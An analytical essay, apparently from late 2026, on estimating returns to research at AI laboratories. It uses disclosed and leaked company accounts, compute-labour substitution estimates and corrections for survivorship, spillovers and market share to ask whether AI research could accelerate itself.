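This simple version assumes that growth would stop without the research, that results arrive immediately and that research spending is the only cost. If research caused only half of growth and its benefits took ten years to arrive, the figure would drop to about $4. Jones and Summers also consider the investment that firms need to put ideas to use, what workers learn on the job, gains in health that GDP misses, and ideas that cross borders. They conclude that the return remains very large under cautious assumptions. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2020) gives their range as $4 to $20 per dollar.

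Multiplying $13.3 by the 5% discount rate gives a yearly return of 67%, fairly close to the 58% that Lucking and colleagues calculated from data on individual firms. Jones and Summers estimate the average return on all research, while Lucking and colleagues estimate the return on the last dollar. With diminishing returns, the average should be higher.

The formula also shows how the social return can stay high while research productivity falls. Suppose real GDP and real research spending both double, while wages and the 1.8% growth rate stay the same. Growth per researcher halves, but each dollar of research still brings $13 of benefit, because 1.8% of an economy twice as large is worth twice as much. Lucking and colleagues use a similar argument to reconcile their stable returns with the decline that Bloom and colleagues found.

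### Could a change in stealing explain the falling yield?

In their 2020 study of that decline, Bloom and colleagues answer the objection about business stealing by arguing that knowledge spillovers outweigh the stealing. The evidence largely supports them on this point, since spillovers are much larger in both studies that measure the two together. But the objection is about company accounts, which include a firm's sales to customers won from rivals but not the value of its research to other firms.

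Business stealing would still not affect an average over all firms, because one firm's gain would offset another's loss. But Bloom and colleagues leave out decades in which a firm shrank. In the fixed market, A's sales grow by 25% when it doubles its research, and B's fall by 37.5%. If a study drops B, it records 25% growth in a market that has not grown. Rivals may also be missing from the data because they are foreign, unlisted or too young.

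A positive average net effect also doesn't establish the trend. Suppose each firm in a sample has 100 researchers in both decades, and they always improve the firm's products by enough to add 4% a year to its sales.

| | Earlier decade | Later decade |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from better products | 4% | 4% |
| Sales won from firms outside the sample | 4% | 2% |
| Sales lost to firms outside the sample | −2% | −3% |
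| Measured growth | 6% | 3% |

Measured research productivity halves, even though the researchers achieve as much as before. The fall could come from winning fewer customers or losing more, and the sample firms' accounts do not show which.

Faster obsolescence has a similar effect on the private return. Suppose a dollar of research earns the firm 30 cents in the first year, and those earnings then shrink each year as rivals bring out better products. The value of the research to the firm is 30 cents divided by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the earnings shrink. At 5% interest, the research is worth $2.00 if the earnings shrink by 10% a year, $1.20 at 20% and 86 cents at 30%. The technical advance is the same in all three cases, and customers keep the benefit when a rival's product builds on it.

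The 37% fall in the effect of a firm's own research on its market value looks like a change of this kind, because the effect on productivity did not fall with it. A rise in obsolescence from 15% to about 27% a year would be enough to produce the fall, and Ando and colleagues estimate an even larger rise for manufacturers. But the job data indicate that products were losing their place to rivals less often. These findings can be partly reconciled. Garcia-Macia and colleagues cover the whole private economy and first remove job losses that affect an entire industry, so they may miss products that lost out to imports. A firm can also make its own old research obsolete by improving on it, which does not count as replacement by a rival. Even so, the evidence that obsolescence has risen is weaker than the manufacturing estimates alone suggest.

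The estimated effect of business stealing is too small to explain the fall in growth per researcher, whichever way stealing has changed. Among listed firms followed for three decades, growth in market value fell from roughly 13% to 7% a year. By Lucking and colleagues' estimates, a firm loses about 0.6% of its market value a year when its rivals' research grows by 7% a year, so doubling the strength of rivalry would remove only another 0.6 points of growth. Kogan and colleagues find larger losses, but even if patenting by the average firm's competitors had risen by a full standard deviation, the firm would lose only about 1% of output a year over the following five years.

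Business stealing could also have raised the number of researchers if firms hired them mainly to keep up with one another, as in the fixed market where both firms double their research and neither grows. The elasticity of a firm's research with respect to its rivals' research rose from 0.025 in the late 1980s to 0.084 in 2010–15, which is some sign of this. But even at 0.084, firms' repeated responses to each other would add only about 9% to an initial increase in spending, whereas the number of researchers in the three-decade sales sample rose 3.8-fold.

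Industry-level data provide a further check, because sales that move between firms in the same industry cancel out. Lashkari and Pearce found that the effect of research on productivity weakened at that level too, which business stealing within industries cannot explain. One group of firms also did not pull ahead at the expense of another. Large and small firms in the slower-growing industries together account for about 70% of manufacturing's slowdown in output per hour, and the largest firms in the fast-growing industries account for about another quarter.

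## Firm-level data and estimates for AI laboratories

Researchers estimating research productivity at AI laboratories have data on only a few firms over a few years. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are young or belong to much larger groups, and until late 2026 most of what outsiders knew about their finances came from leaks. Manufacturers, by contrast, have filed accounts and answered census questions for decades.

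### What each laboratory has made public

The fullest accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public. It did so on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter figures a week later. Sacra, an investment research firm, gives the main numbers in its profile *Anthropic*. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier, and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, up from $4.4 billion. It lost $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, and its operating loss was $1.3 billion. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November, and it was valued at $1.3 trillion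 at the close that day, according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026).

OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan 2026). Its audited 2025 accounts leaked through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year.

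Revenue figures for different laboratories may not be comparable. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price as its own revenue and treats the marketplace's share as a marketing cost. If a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100, while a company that counted only its own share would report $80.

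For the other laboratories, the most useful collection is Epoch AI's database of AI companies (*Leading AI companies*, updated 23 November 2026). Epoch AI gathers figures on revenue, funding, staff and computing costs from company statements and press reports, rates each one "confident" or "likely", and warns against treating any single figure as completely reliable. It also keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which could eventually help distinguish research staff from sales staff.

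Google and Meta publish detailed accounts, but these cover the whole company, whose main business is advertising. Epoch AI's staff count for Google covers the AI division, so it may leave out the kind of support staff included in OpenAI's total. For 2014 to 2023, Whitfill and Wu use the total staff pay reported in Google DeepMind's own financial statements.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 at a value of $1.77 trillion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes SpaceX's first profit as a public company to its AI business. But Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent AI servers, according to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. SpaceX's AI revenue is therefore a poor guide to xAI's research, because some of it comes from renting hardware to a competitor.

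DeepSeek does not publish comparable accounts, so outsiders have to estimate its staff, pay and computing. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their finances when they listed in January 2026.

| Laboratory | Revenue | Research spending and computing | Staff | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $33.2bn, Jan–Sept 2026 (disclosed) | $18.8bn on all computing, Jan–Sept 2026 (disclosed) | 5,300 (disclosed) | $1.3tn, November 2026 (market price) |
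| OpenAI | $13.1bn, 2025 (leaked) | $34bn total costs, 2025 (leaked) | Estimates only | $300bn, 2025 funding round (reported) |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | Total pay to 2023 (disclosed) | Estimates only | Part of Alphabet |
| Meta | Whole company only (disclosed) | Whole company only (disclosed) | Estimates only | Whole company only (market price) |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Part of SpaceX | Estimates only | Part of SpaceX |
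| DeepSeek | Not public | Estimates only | Estimates only | Not public |

Leaked figures can be accurate. Press reports from December 2025 put Anthropic's revenue for the year at $4.5 billion, and the company later disclosed $4.585 billion. In a breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI used the same reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research, $2.7 billion on computing for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The disclosed totals do not confirm this split, because they combine computing for research with computing for customers.

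Data on technical progress are the hardest to find. Epoch AI estimates how much computing went into training notable models, but that is an input. Measuring progress requires knowing how the amount of computing a laboratory needs to reach a fixed level of performance changes from year to year, and no such series is public for most laboratories.

### Can computing replace researchers?

Erdil and colleagues wrote their 2024 survey, which is mainly about method, before most of these figures existed. Besides dividing growth rates and running regressions, they propose two ways of estimating r that allow for random shocks to progress. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, and works best with plenty of data. Bayesian estimation combines the data with prior beliefs, which suits it to scarce data like that for AI laboratories.

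Erdil and colleagues use the open-source chess program Stockfish as an example. Its efficiency improved in small steps from 2013, then jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. A model that assumes smooth progress fits such a jump poorly, because one good idea can outweigh years of steady effort. Erdil and colleagues also point out that software progress depends on computing power for experiments, which a count of researchers leaves out.

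*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* includes computing explicitly. In the notation used for the idea production function, its model is:

growth rate of A = θ × F(K, L)^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, θ (theta) sets the scale, K is computing for research and L is research labour. F combines the two inputs into research effort:

F(K, L) = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

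γ is the weight on computing. σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, for instance by designing smaller and cleverer experiments. Below 1, a fixed amount of computing eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu then consider the forecasters' case, in which AI can do all the research, but hold the stock of computing fixed. Whether progress accelerates without limit depends on σ.

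| σ | Condition for accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, so r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ) × λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find as technology advances |

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 as an example. With these values, progress accelerates if σ is above 1. It slows if σ is 1 and computing has half the weight, because λ then counts for only 0.70. It also slows if σ is below 1, because β is positive. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since even a constant number of human researchers would then produce accelerating progress.

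To estimate σ, they assume that each laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of computing and staff for the research it wants to do. This implies:

log (K/L) = σ × log (wage / price of computing) + constant

If computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to researchers and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much computing per researcher, σ is 2. If it keeps using the same amount of computing per researcher, σ is zero.

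The sample covers OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022, DeepMind from 2014 and DeepSeek from 2023. That makes 25 firm-years, although the results table lists 27 observations. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a commercial database, and include staff who do no research. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for its early years, OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements and salary websites. They measured the price of computing by the rental price of the chips each laboratory was probably using.

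The research computing series is the weakest because Whitfill and Wu applied a single ratio to every laboratory in every year. They took the ratio from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024.

Whitfill and Wu ran the regression with a constant for each laboratory and got a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, researchers and computing can easily replace each other. But useful experiments may need to get larger as models do, so they also ran a version that replaces K with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the scale of its largest models. This adds training computing to the regression, and σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing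 without extra experiments.

The results conflict because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs 10 times as much. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If the input is defined as computing, this looks like switching to a cheaper input, but if it is defined as large experiments, it looks like paying more for something indispensable.

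Whitfill and Wu say the data are better for the simple version, and that including training computing should not have changed the result if the simple version were correct. But the fixed ratio of one third is a serious problem for the alternative, because it implies that every laboratory could always run the same number of large experiments. Research computing and training computing then move together by assumption, so the only information about σ comes from how headcount responded to prices at a given amount of training, and four companies provide very little of it.

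Neither version estimates the returns to research. A forecaster can use σ to determine which condition in the table applies, but needs other sources for λ and β.

Later theory describes the role of AI labour in more detail. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, some of which only humans can do. In the model, better technology increases the amount of AI research each chip can do and reduces the share of tasks that need a human. The paper is theoretical and leaves a full account of computing, including its use in experiments, to future work. Forecasters' values of r for AI, such as those of Chan and colleagues, still come from subfields of AI research and not from the laboratories' accounts.

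### The ratio calculation for Anthropic

Anthropic's filing gives computing costs for the same nine months of 2025 and 2026, which allows a smaller version of the calculation that Bloom and colleagues ran on decades of accounts. Those costs rose 4.3-fold, which is close to the longer trend. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds growth of about fourfold a year since 2023, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The calculation assumes for now that research input also rose 4.3-fold.

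Annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and, by Sacra's estimate, to $80 billion by the end of October 2026. Ordinary percentages are misleading when growth is this fast, so the rates here are continuous: the natural logarithm of the growth factor divided by the number of years. The rate was 220% for 2025 (the logarithm of 9) and 262% a year for the first ten months of 2026. The growth rate therefore rose by a factor of 1.2 while input rose by a factor of 4.3, so research productivity fell by a factor of 3.6. Dividing the logarithm of 3.6, about 1.28, by the average growth rate of 2.41 gives a β of 0.53 and, with λ at 1, an r of 1.9.

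Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) puts the company's value above $2 trillion on the morning of its first day of trading, but the value at the end of that day was $1.3 trillion. The share price fell only 13% during the day, from $111.50 to about $97, so the two valuations must also count different numbers of shares.

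No comparable public figures exist for Anthropic's training efficiency, so the table shows two assumed rates. The computing needed for a given result falls threefold every year under one and tenfold under the other.

| Measure of progress | Growth per year, earlier period | Growth per year, later period | Research productivity fell by a factor of | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | 220% | 262% | 3.6 | 1.9 |
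| Valuation, using the closing figure | 199% | 164% | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Valuation, using the opening figure | 199% | 221% | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Training efficiency, threefold a year (assumed) | 110% | 110% | 4.3 | 0.75 |
| Training efficiency, tenfold a year (assumed) | 230% | 230% | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Research productivity falls steeply on every measure, which is almost inevitable when research input quadruples in a year. Estimates of r range from 0.75 to 1.9 for the same company with the same research input. Choosing between two valuations from the same day changes the estimate by half a point.

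Both rows for training efficiency show the same 4.3-fold fall because each assumes a steady rate of improvement. But r is below 1 if efficiency improves threefold a year and well above 1 if it improves tenfold. If the rate had risen from threefold in 2025 to fivefold in 2026, r would be about 1.3.

Training efficiency is the closest of the three measures to what forecasters mean by A, because it describes the software itself. But it is also the only one whose calculation required an assumption.

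### Why the input is hard to count

The calculation used all of Anthropic's computing costs, including the cost of answering customers' requests. Epoch AI's breakdown assumes that answering requests cost 60% of revenue in 2025. The share must have fallen since, because 60% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be $19.9 billion, more than the company's entire computing bill. The estimate of research computing depends heavily on how far the share fell. At 60%, research accounted for about $2.9 billion of the bill for the first nine months of 2025. The table compares that with three possibilities for 2026.

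| Cost of serving customers in 2026, share of revenue | Research computing, Jan–Sept 2026 | Growth since 2025 | r by revenue | r by training efficiency, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12.2bn | 4.3-fold | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 30% | $8.8bn | 3.1-fold | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 40% | $5.5bn | 1.9-fold | 5.0 | 1.7 |

If efficiency triples each year, r can be above or below 1, depending on a cost split that cannot be determined from Anthropic's published totals.

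Spending is also an inconsistent measure of computing because prices vary. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones. If the short-term price was twice the long-term price, that money bought computing worth only $2.5 billion at the long-term price, and the quarter's $9.9 billion bill overstates the amount of computing by about a third. Over several years, spending tends to understate growth in computing because computing gets cheaper.

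Dividing research spending by a wage, the usual way to estimate effective researchers, makes little sense for AI laboratories because they spend so much on computing. Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 comes to about $25 billion a year. At an assumed $500,000 per researcher, that equals 50,000 effective researchers, over nine times the company's entire staff. The same problem arises at MiniMax, where research computing cost about three times as much as staff, and at Z.ai, where it cost two and a half times as much, according to the accounts that Epoch AI analysed. Dividing pay by a wage and computing costs by the price of computing would be more accurate, but combining the two results requires a value for σ, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

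AI now does part of the research, but headcounts don't include it. Suppose AI does a quarter of the research labour at a laboratory, up from almost none a year earlier, and the number of staff hasn't changed. The same staff now do three quarters of the total, so research labour has grown by about a third while the headcount has stayed flat. The real share is hard to measure because AI may take on projects that a laboratory would never have paid a person to do.

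Whitfill and Wu could largely avoid this problem because their data end in 2024. They assume that AI contributed no research labour up to then, though they call 2024 borderline and get similar results when they exclude that year. Anyone extending their panel to 2026 would have to drop the assumption. In its amended filing, Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as a business plan centred on AI that improves AI.

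Computing costs include running Claude, but they value its work at the price of the chips rather than the wage of the engineer it replaces. Suppose a task used to take $1,000 of an engineer's time and Claude now does it for $10 of computing. Measured input falls by 99%, so research productivity on that task appears to rise 100-fold, although the task and result are the same. If the laboratory spends the savings on more such tasks, its spending stays flat while its research labour multiplies. An economist using the spending figures would conclude that ideas had become easier to find, and would set β too low and r too high.

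## Judging an estimate drawn from a few AI laboratories

A laboratory's r can mislead a forecaster even if every figure in its accounts is correct, because the accounts describe one successful company and the forecast is about a whole field of research.

### The quantity a forecaster needs

A forecaster judging whether AI research could speed itself up needs the technical yield of the whole field, meaning how fast AI software improves relative to the growth of all the research behind it. Neither the private nor the social return measures this. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that halves the computing needed for a given result, doubling the efficiency of the best software in the field. The laboratory's private return depends on how long it can keep the method secret and how many customers it gains. The social return depends on what cheaper AI is worth to everyone who uses it.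 Either could be large or small for the same technical advance. If two rivals independently find the method a month later, all three laboratories may profit from a single advance in the field's software.

While people still do some of the research, even a correct estimate of r doesn't settle whether progress can sustain its own acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply r by two further elasticities: how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when software becomes more efficient. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They set r at about 1, because software efficiency and research input have both been tripling each year. With that r, the product reaches 1 only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines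 many benchmarks, raises research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, whose score had risen 16 points since early 2025, which is about 9% per point. The product is then roughly 0.56, and r would have to be about 1.8 for it to reach 1. The researchers think the engineers' figure is too high, but they also expect the gain per point to increase.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r from figures for a single laboratory, OpenAI, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's spending on computing grew by 130% a year and its staff by 85%, both as continuous rates. Computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so the weighted average of the two rates is 115%. The computing needed to train a model to a given standard fell by a factor of about three each year,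 a continuous rate of 110%. Dividing 110 by 115 gives an r of 0.96, close enough to 1 that a small bias in either direction matters.

### Laboratories that dropped out

The four laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* were all still leading developers when its data ended in 2024. Several well-funded competitors were not, including the three in the table, which raised a total of $1.8 billion in 2023 and lost their leaders to larger companies within a year and a half.

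| Laboratory | Raised in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | $1.3bn | Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024 |
| Adept | $350m | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team in June 2024 |
| Character.AI | $150m | Google hired its two founders in August 2024, and the company began to rely more on other developers' models |

For comparison, Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing. The three companies have not published how much they spent on research, so the amounts they raised are only a rough guide to that spending.

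As with listed firms, leaving out failures overstates the level of research productivity, but it can understate r, because r compares growth rates. Suppose the laboratories that later failed did a fifth of the field's research at the start of a three-year period and none at the end. If research at the survivors grew by 115% a year, research in the whole field grew by about 108%, so the same technical progress implies a higher r when the whole field is counted.

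This assumes that progress means improvement in the best software anyone has. If an economist instead averages the progress of each surviving laboratory, luck biases the estimate of r upwards, because laboratories whose research went badly are more likely to have disappeared.

Takeovers and mergers distort the survivors' records too. Google merged its Brain laboratory into DeepMind in 2023, and a staff count for DeepMind could jump that year even if Google hired nobody. Hall's rule for listed manufacturers, which ends a firm's record wherever its figures jump, would leave very little data here. It is better to add Brain's figures to DeepMind's for the years before the merger.

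### Entrants and changing inputs

New laboratories have the opposite effect from failed ones. If entrants do half as much research as the existing laboratories by the end of the three years, total research grew by about 129% a year instead of 115%, and r falls to 0.86. Whitfill and Wu's panel represents entry poorly because OpenAI and DeepMind supply 20 of the 25 firm-years in its stated coverage, while Anthropic supplies three and DeepSeek two.

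Within each laboratory, spending has shifted from salaries to computing. Ho and Whitfill's simplest calculation puts computing at 59% of OpenAI's research budget in 2024. The share rises to about 75% when they allow for share awards and count only research staff. The choice of share as the weight on computing barely affects r, which is 0.99 with the first and 0.93 with the second. But it matters a lot if computing cannot grow during an acceleration, because the weight then determines how much additional researchers can help.

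Spending also needs adjusting for prices. Cunningham and colleagues recommend subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in spending, but note that no existing price index suits AI research. If computing became 25% cheaper each year, OpenAI's research input grew by 134% a year and r is 0.82. Counting the cost of serving customers as research spending adds another error. For Anthropic, this error makes r too low unless that cost fell to about a fifth of revenue.

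Estimates conflict on how laboratories divide research computing between experiments and final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. That ratio is nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu used one to three. An error of that size would not harm Whitfill and Wu's regression if it were the same every year, because the regression's constant for each laboratory would absorb it. But estimates for a single year differ so much that outsiders can hardly know how the ratio has changed.

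Laboratories have also begun to spend research computing on running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth would bring the share to 10% if it began at 0.1%, but only to 1% if it began at 0.01%. Cunningham and colleagues leave this input out of their estimate because the starting share is unknown.

### Revenue from a growing market

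The r of 1.9 calculated from Anthropic's revenue assumes that the revenue growth reflects better software, but some of it came from the whole market expanding and some from Anthropic's rising share. You and Bye's totals imply that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by about 190% a year between January and August 2026. Anthropic's revenue alone grew by 262% a year over roughly the same months, so about 70 points, or a quarter of its growth, came from a larger share.

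OpenAI's revenue was also rising, so unlike in a fixed market, Anthropic could have raised its share by winning most of the new customers without taking any from OpenAI. How Anthropic gained share hardly matters to a forecaster, because a higher share is not a technical advance of the field in either case. If Anthropic gained share at the same pace in 2025, removing 70 points from its growth in both years lowers r from 1.9 to 1.4.

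The remaining revenue is still a poor measure of technical progress. A company that gives its employees access to an AI model for the first time adds to the laboratory's revenue even if the model has not changed for a year. Revenue can also understate progress, because laboratories that compete on price pass much of the benefit of better software on to customers.

### Ideas that move between laboratories

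Laboratories learn from published papers, from one another's products and from people who change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the staff who left Inflection took what they had learned to Microsoft. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. Language models depend on them, but they came from computer vision researchers, whom a count of language researchers would leave out.

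The lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives some idea of how quickly competitors catch up. Estimates of this lag vary with the measure used.

| Source | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months for the best open-weight model, 6 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
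| *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Interconnects | 6 to 18 months throughout |

Raschka's figure, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses its own capabilities index, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate on that index was three months. The cybersecurity figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and reports a longer lag on private tests than on public ones. This suggests that public tests overstate how well open models perform, possibly because developers can train for tests they have seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes the gap's stability as remarkable, given that open laboratories have far smaller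 budgets.

Suppose a follower does a tenth as much research as the leader, learns nothing from the leader, and increases its research by 115% a year. It would need two years to reach the leader's current level of research, so its software would be about two years behind. The observed lags are mostly well under a year, so followers probably get much of their progress from others. Some of this may be copying rather than learning, since a developer can train its model on a better model's answers. That narrows the gap in capability without giving the follower the leader's methods.

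Spillovers bias a laboratory's r downwards if the outside research it uses grows more slowly than its own. Ho and Whitfill think this is likely, because staff and computing have probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. If a third of the useful research happens outside the laboratory and grows by 40% a year, total input grows by 90% and r rises from 0.96 to 1.2. They add that the correction may need to be smaller, because outsiders' ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models.

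The correction can reverse if only one laboratory automates its research. That laboratory would speed up its own two thirds of the input but not the third that comes from outside. Its feedback parameter is two thirds of 1.2, or about 0.8. The spillovers that raise r for the field therefore make it harder for one laboratory to accelerate alone.

### What four laboratories can establish

Suppose an economist estimates the trend in research productivity at four laboratories and finds a fall at every one. A sign-flip test measures how easily chance could produce such agreement. If there is no true trend, and errors in either direction are equally likely, each estimate is as likely to be positive as negative, so the four estimates have 16 equally likely patterns of signs. Two of these, all negative and all positive, are as extreme as the result, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/16,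 or 0.125, however steep the falls. With five laboratories the minimum is 0.0625. At least six are needed for a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Observing the same laboratories for more years helps less than it seems, because Whitfill and Wu's standard errors, which allow for similarities between one laboratory's years, are reliable only with many laboratories. A common correction for having only four is to multiply the standard error by 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. This gives their estimate of σ in the simple version, 2.58, a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.7. They also report standard errors from simulations that are about twice as large. Applying the same multiplier to these is crude, but it gives intervals of 0.5 to 4.7 for the simple version and −1.4 to 1.2 for the version with large experiments. Both intervals include 1, so neither estimate shows whether researchers can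 make up for scarce computing.

Four laboratories also provide less information than four independent trials, because they recruit the same people, read the same papers and benefit from the same surges of investment. If the correlation between any two laboratories' outcomes is 0.5, the average of all four is as informative as an average of 1.6 independent laboratories. At a correlation of 0.8, the equivalent number is 1.2.

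Steady growth also makes λ and β hard to separate, because research and technology rise together. Erdil and colleagues use a rule of thumb to estimate how much information remains, multiplying the number of observations by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between research and technology. In the American data they studied, ρ was 0.974. With the same correlation, the 27 observations in Whitfill and Wu's regression would be worth about 1.4 for this purpose. The ratio of λ to β, r, is easier to estimate if research and technology both grow steadily.

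But growth can be far from steady. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of software efficiency and daily figures on testing. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the rates gives an r of 2.4. Their maximum likelihood estimate, which allows for sudden jumps, is 0.83. Ho and Whitfill, in their calculation for OpenAI, and Cunningham and colleagues also divide growth rates, but they have much less data for checking whether growth was steady.

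### How far plausible corrections move r

The table starts from the OpenAI figures and changes one assumption at a time. The corrections for failed laboratories and entrants are based on the assumption that OpenAI's growth is typical of surviving laboratories. The sizes of most corrections are illustrative.

| Assumption changed | Software progress per year | Research growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
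| None | 110% | 115% | 0.96 |
| Staff are the only research input | 110% | 85% | 1.3 |
| A third of useful research is outside, growing 40% a year | 110% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Failed laboratories did a fifth of research at the start | 110% | 108% | 1.0 |
| AI does a quarter of research labour by the end | 110% | 118% | 0.93 |
| Entrants add half as much research again by the end | 110% | 129% | 0.86 |
| Computing gets 25% cheaper each year | 110% | 134% | 0.82 |
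| Efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year | 92% | 115% | 0.80 |
| Efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year | 125% | 115% | 1.1 |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year | 230% | 115% | 2.0 |

Accounting for entrants, cheaper computing and AI labour, and assuming 2.5-fold efficiency growth, gives an r of 0.6. Accounting for outside research and failed laboratories, and assuming 3.5-fold growth, gives 1.5. Replacing the 3.5-fold rate with tenfold growth raises r to 2.7. All three efficiency rates come from published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. They differ partly because the lowest covers only the first stage of training, while the others cover everything that improves a model.

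*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar range by a different method. It divides efficiency growth of 92% a year by staff growth of 86% to get an r of 1.07. Drawing each input at random from its plausible values gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, with r above 1 in 56% of draws. In its model, acceleration also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and both conditions hold in 49% of draws. The paper warns against reading the 49% as a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

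Much of the disagreement about that rate concerns scale. Researchers measured efficiency while the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, and some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that progress is 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but 1.5-fold for small ones. Using the lower figure reduces r to 0.35. If laboratories could no longer build larger models, part of the historical progress might not continue, and an r based on it would be too high for forecasting that case.

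A fixed supply of computing also limits experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which researchers can partly substitute for computing (σ equal to 1). If computing has a weight of two thirds, a 1% increase in researchers adds only a third of a percent to research effort, so the forecaster should divide r by three, which reduces even an estimate of 2.7 to 0.9. Corrections for failed firms or market share are small compared with the uncertainty about σ.

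### The case for using laboratory data anyway

Data from AI laboratories at least come from the right kind of research. An estimate from thousands of manufacturers has a much smaller statistical error, but applying it to AI assumes that improving software is like improving pumps, and adding more manufacturers to the sample does not test that assumption.

Technical output is also easier to define than in most industries. An economist can measure how much computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on a fixed test, without needing a price index or adjusting for markups or market share. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* relies partly on an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, but the improvement is clear. Few manufacturers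 publish comparable data on their products.

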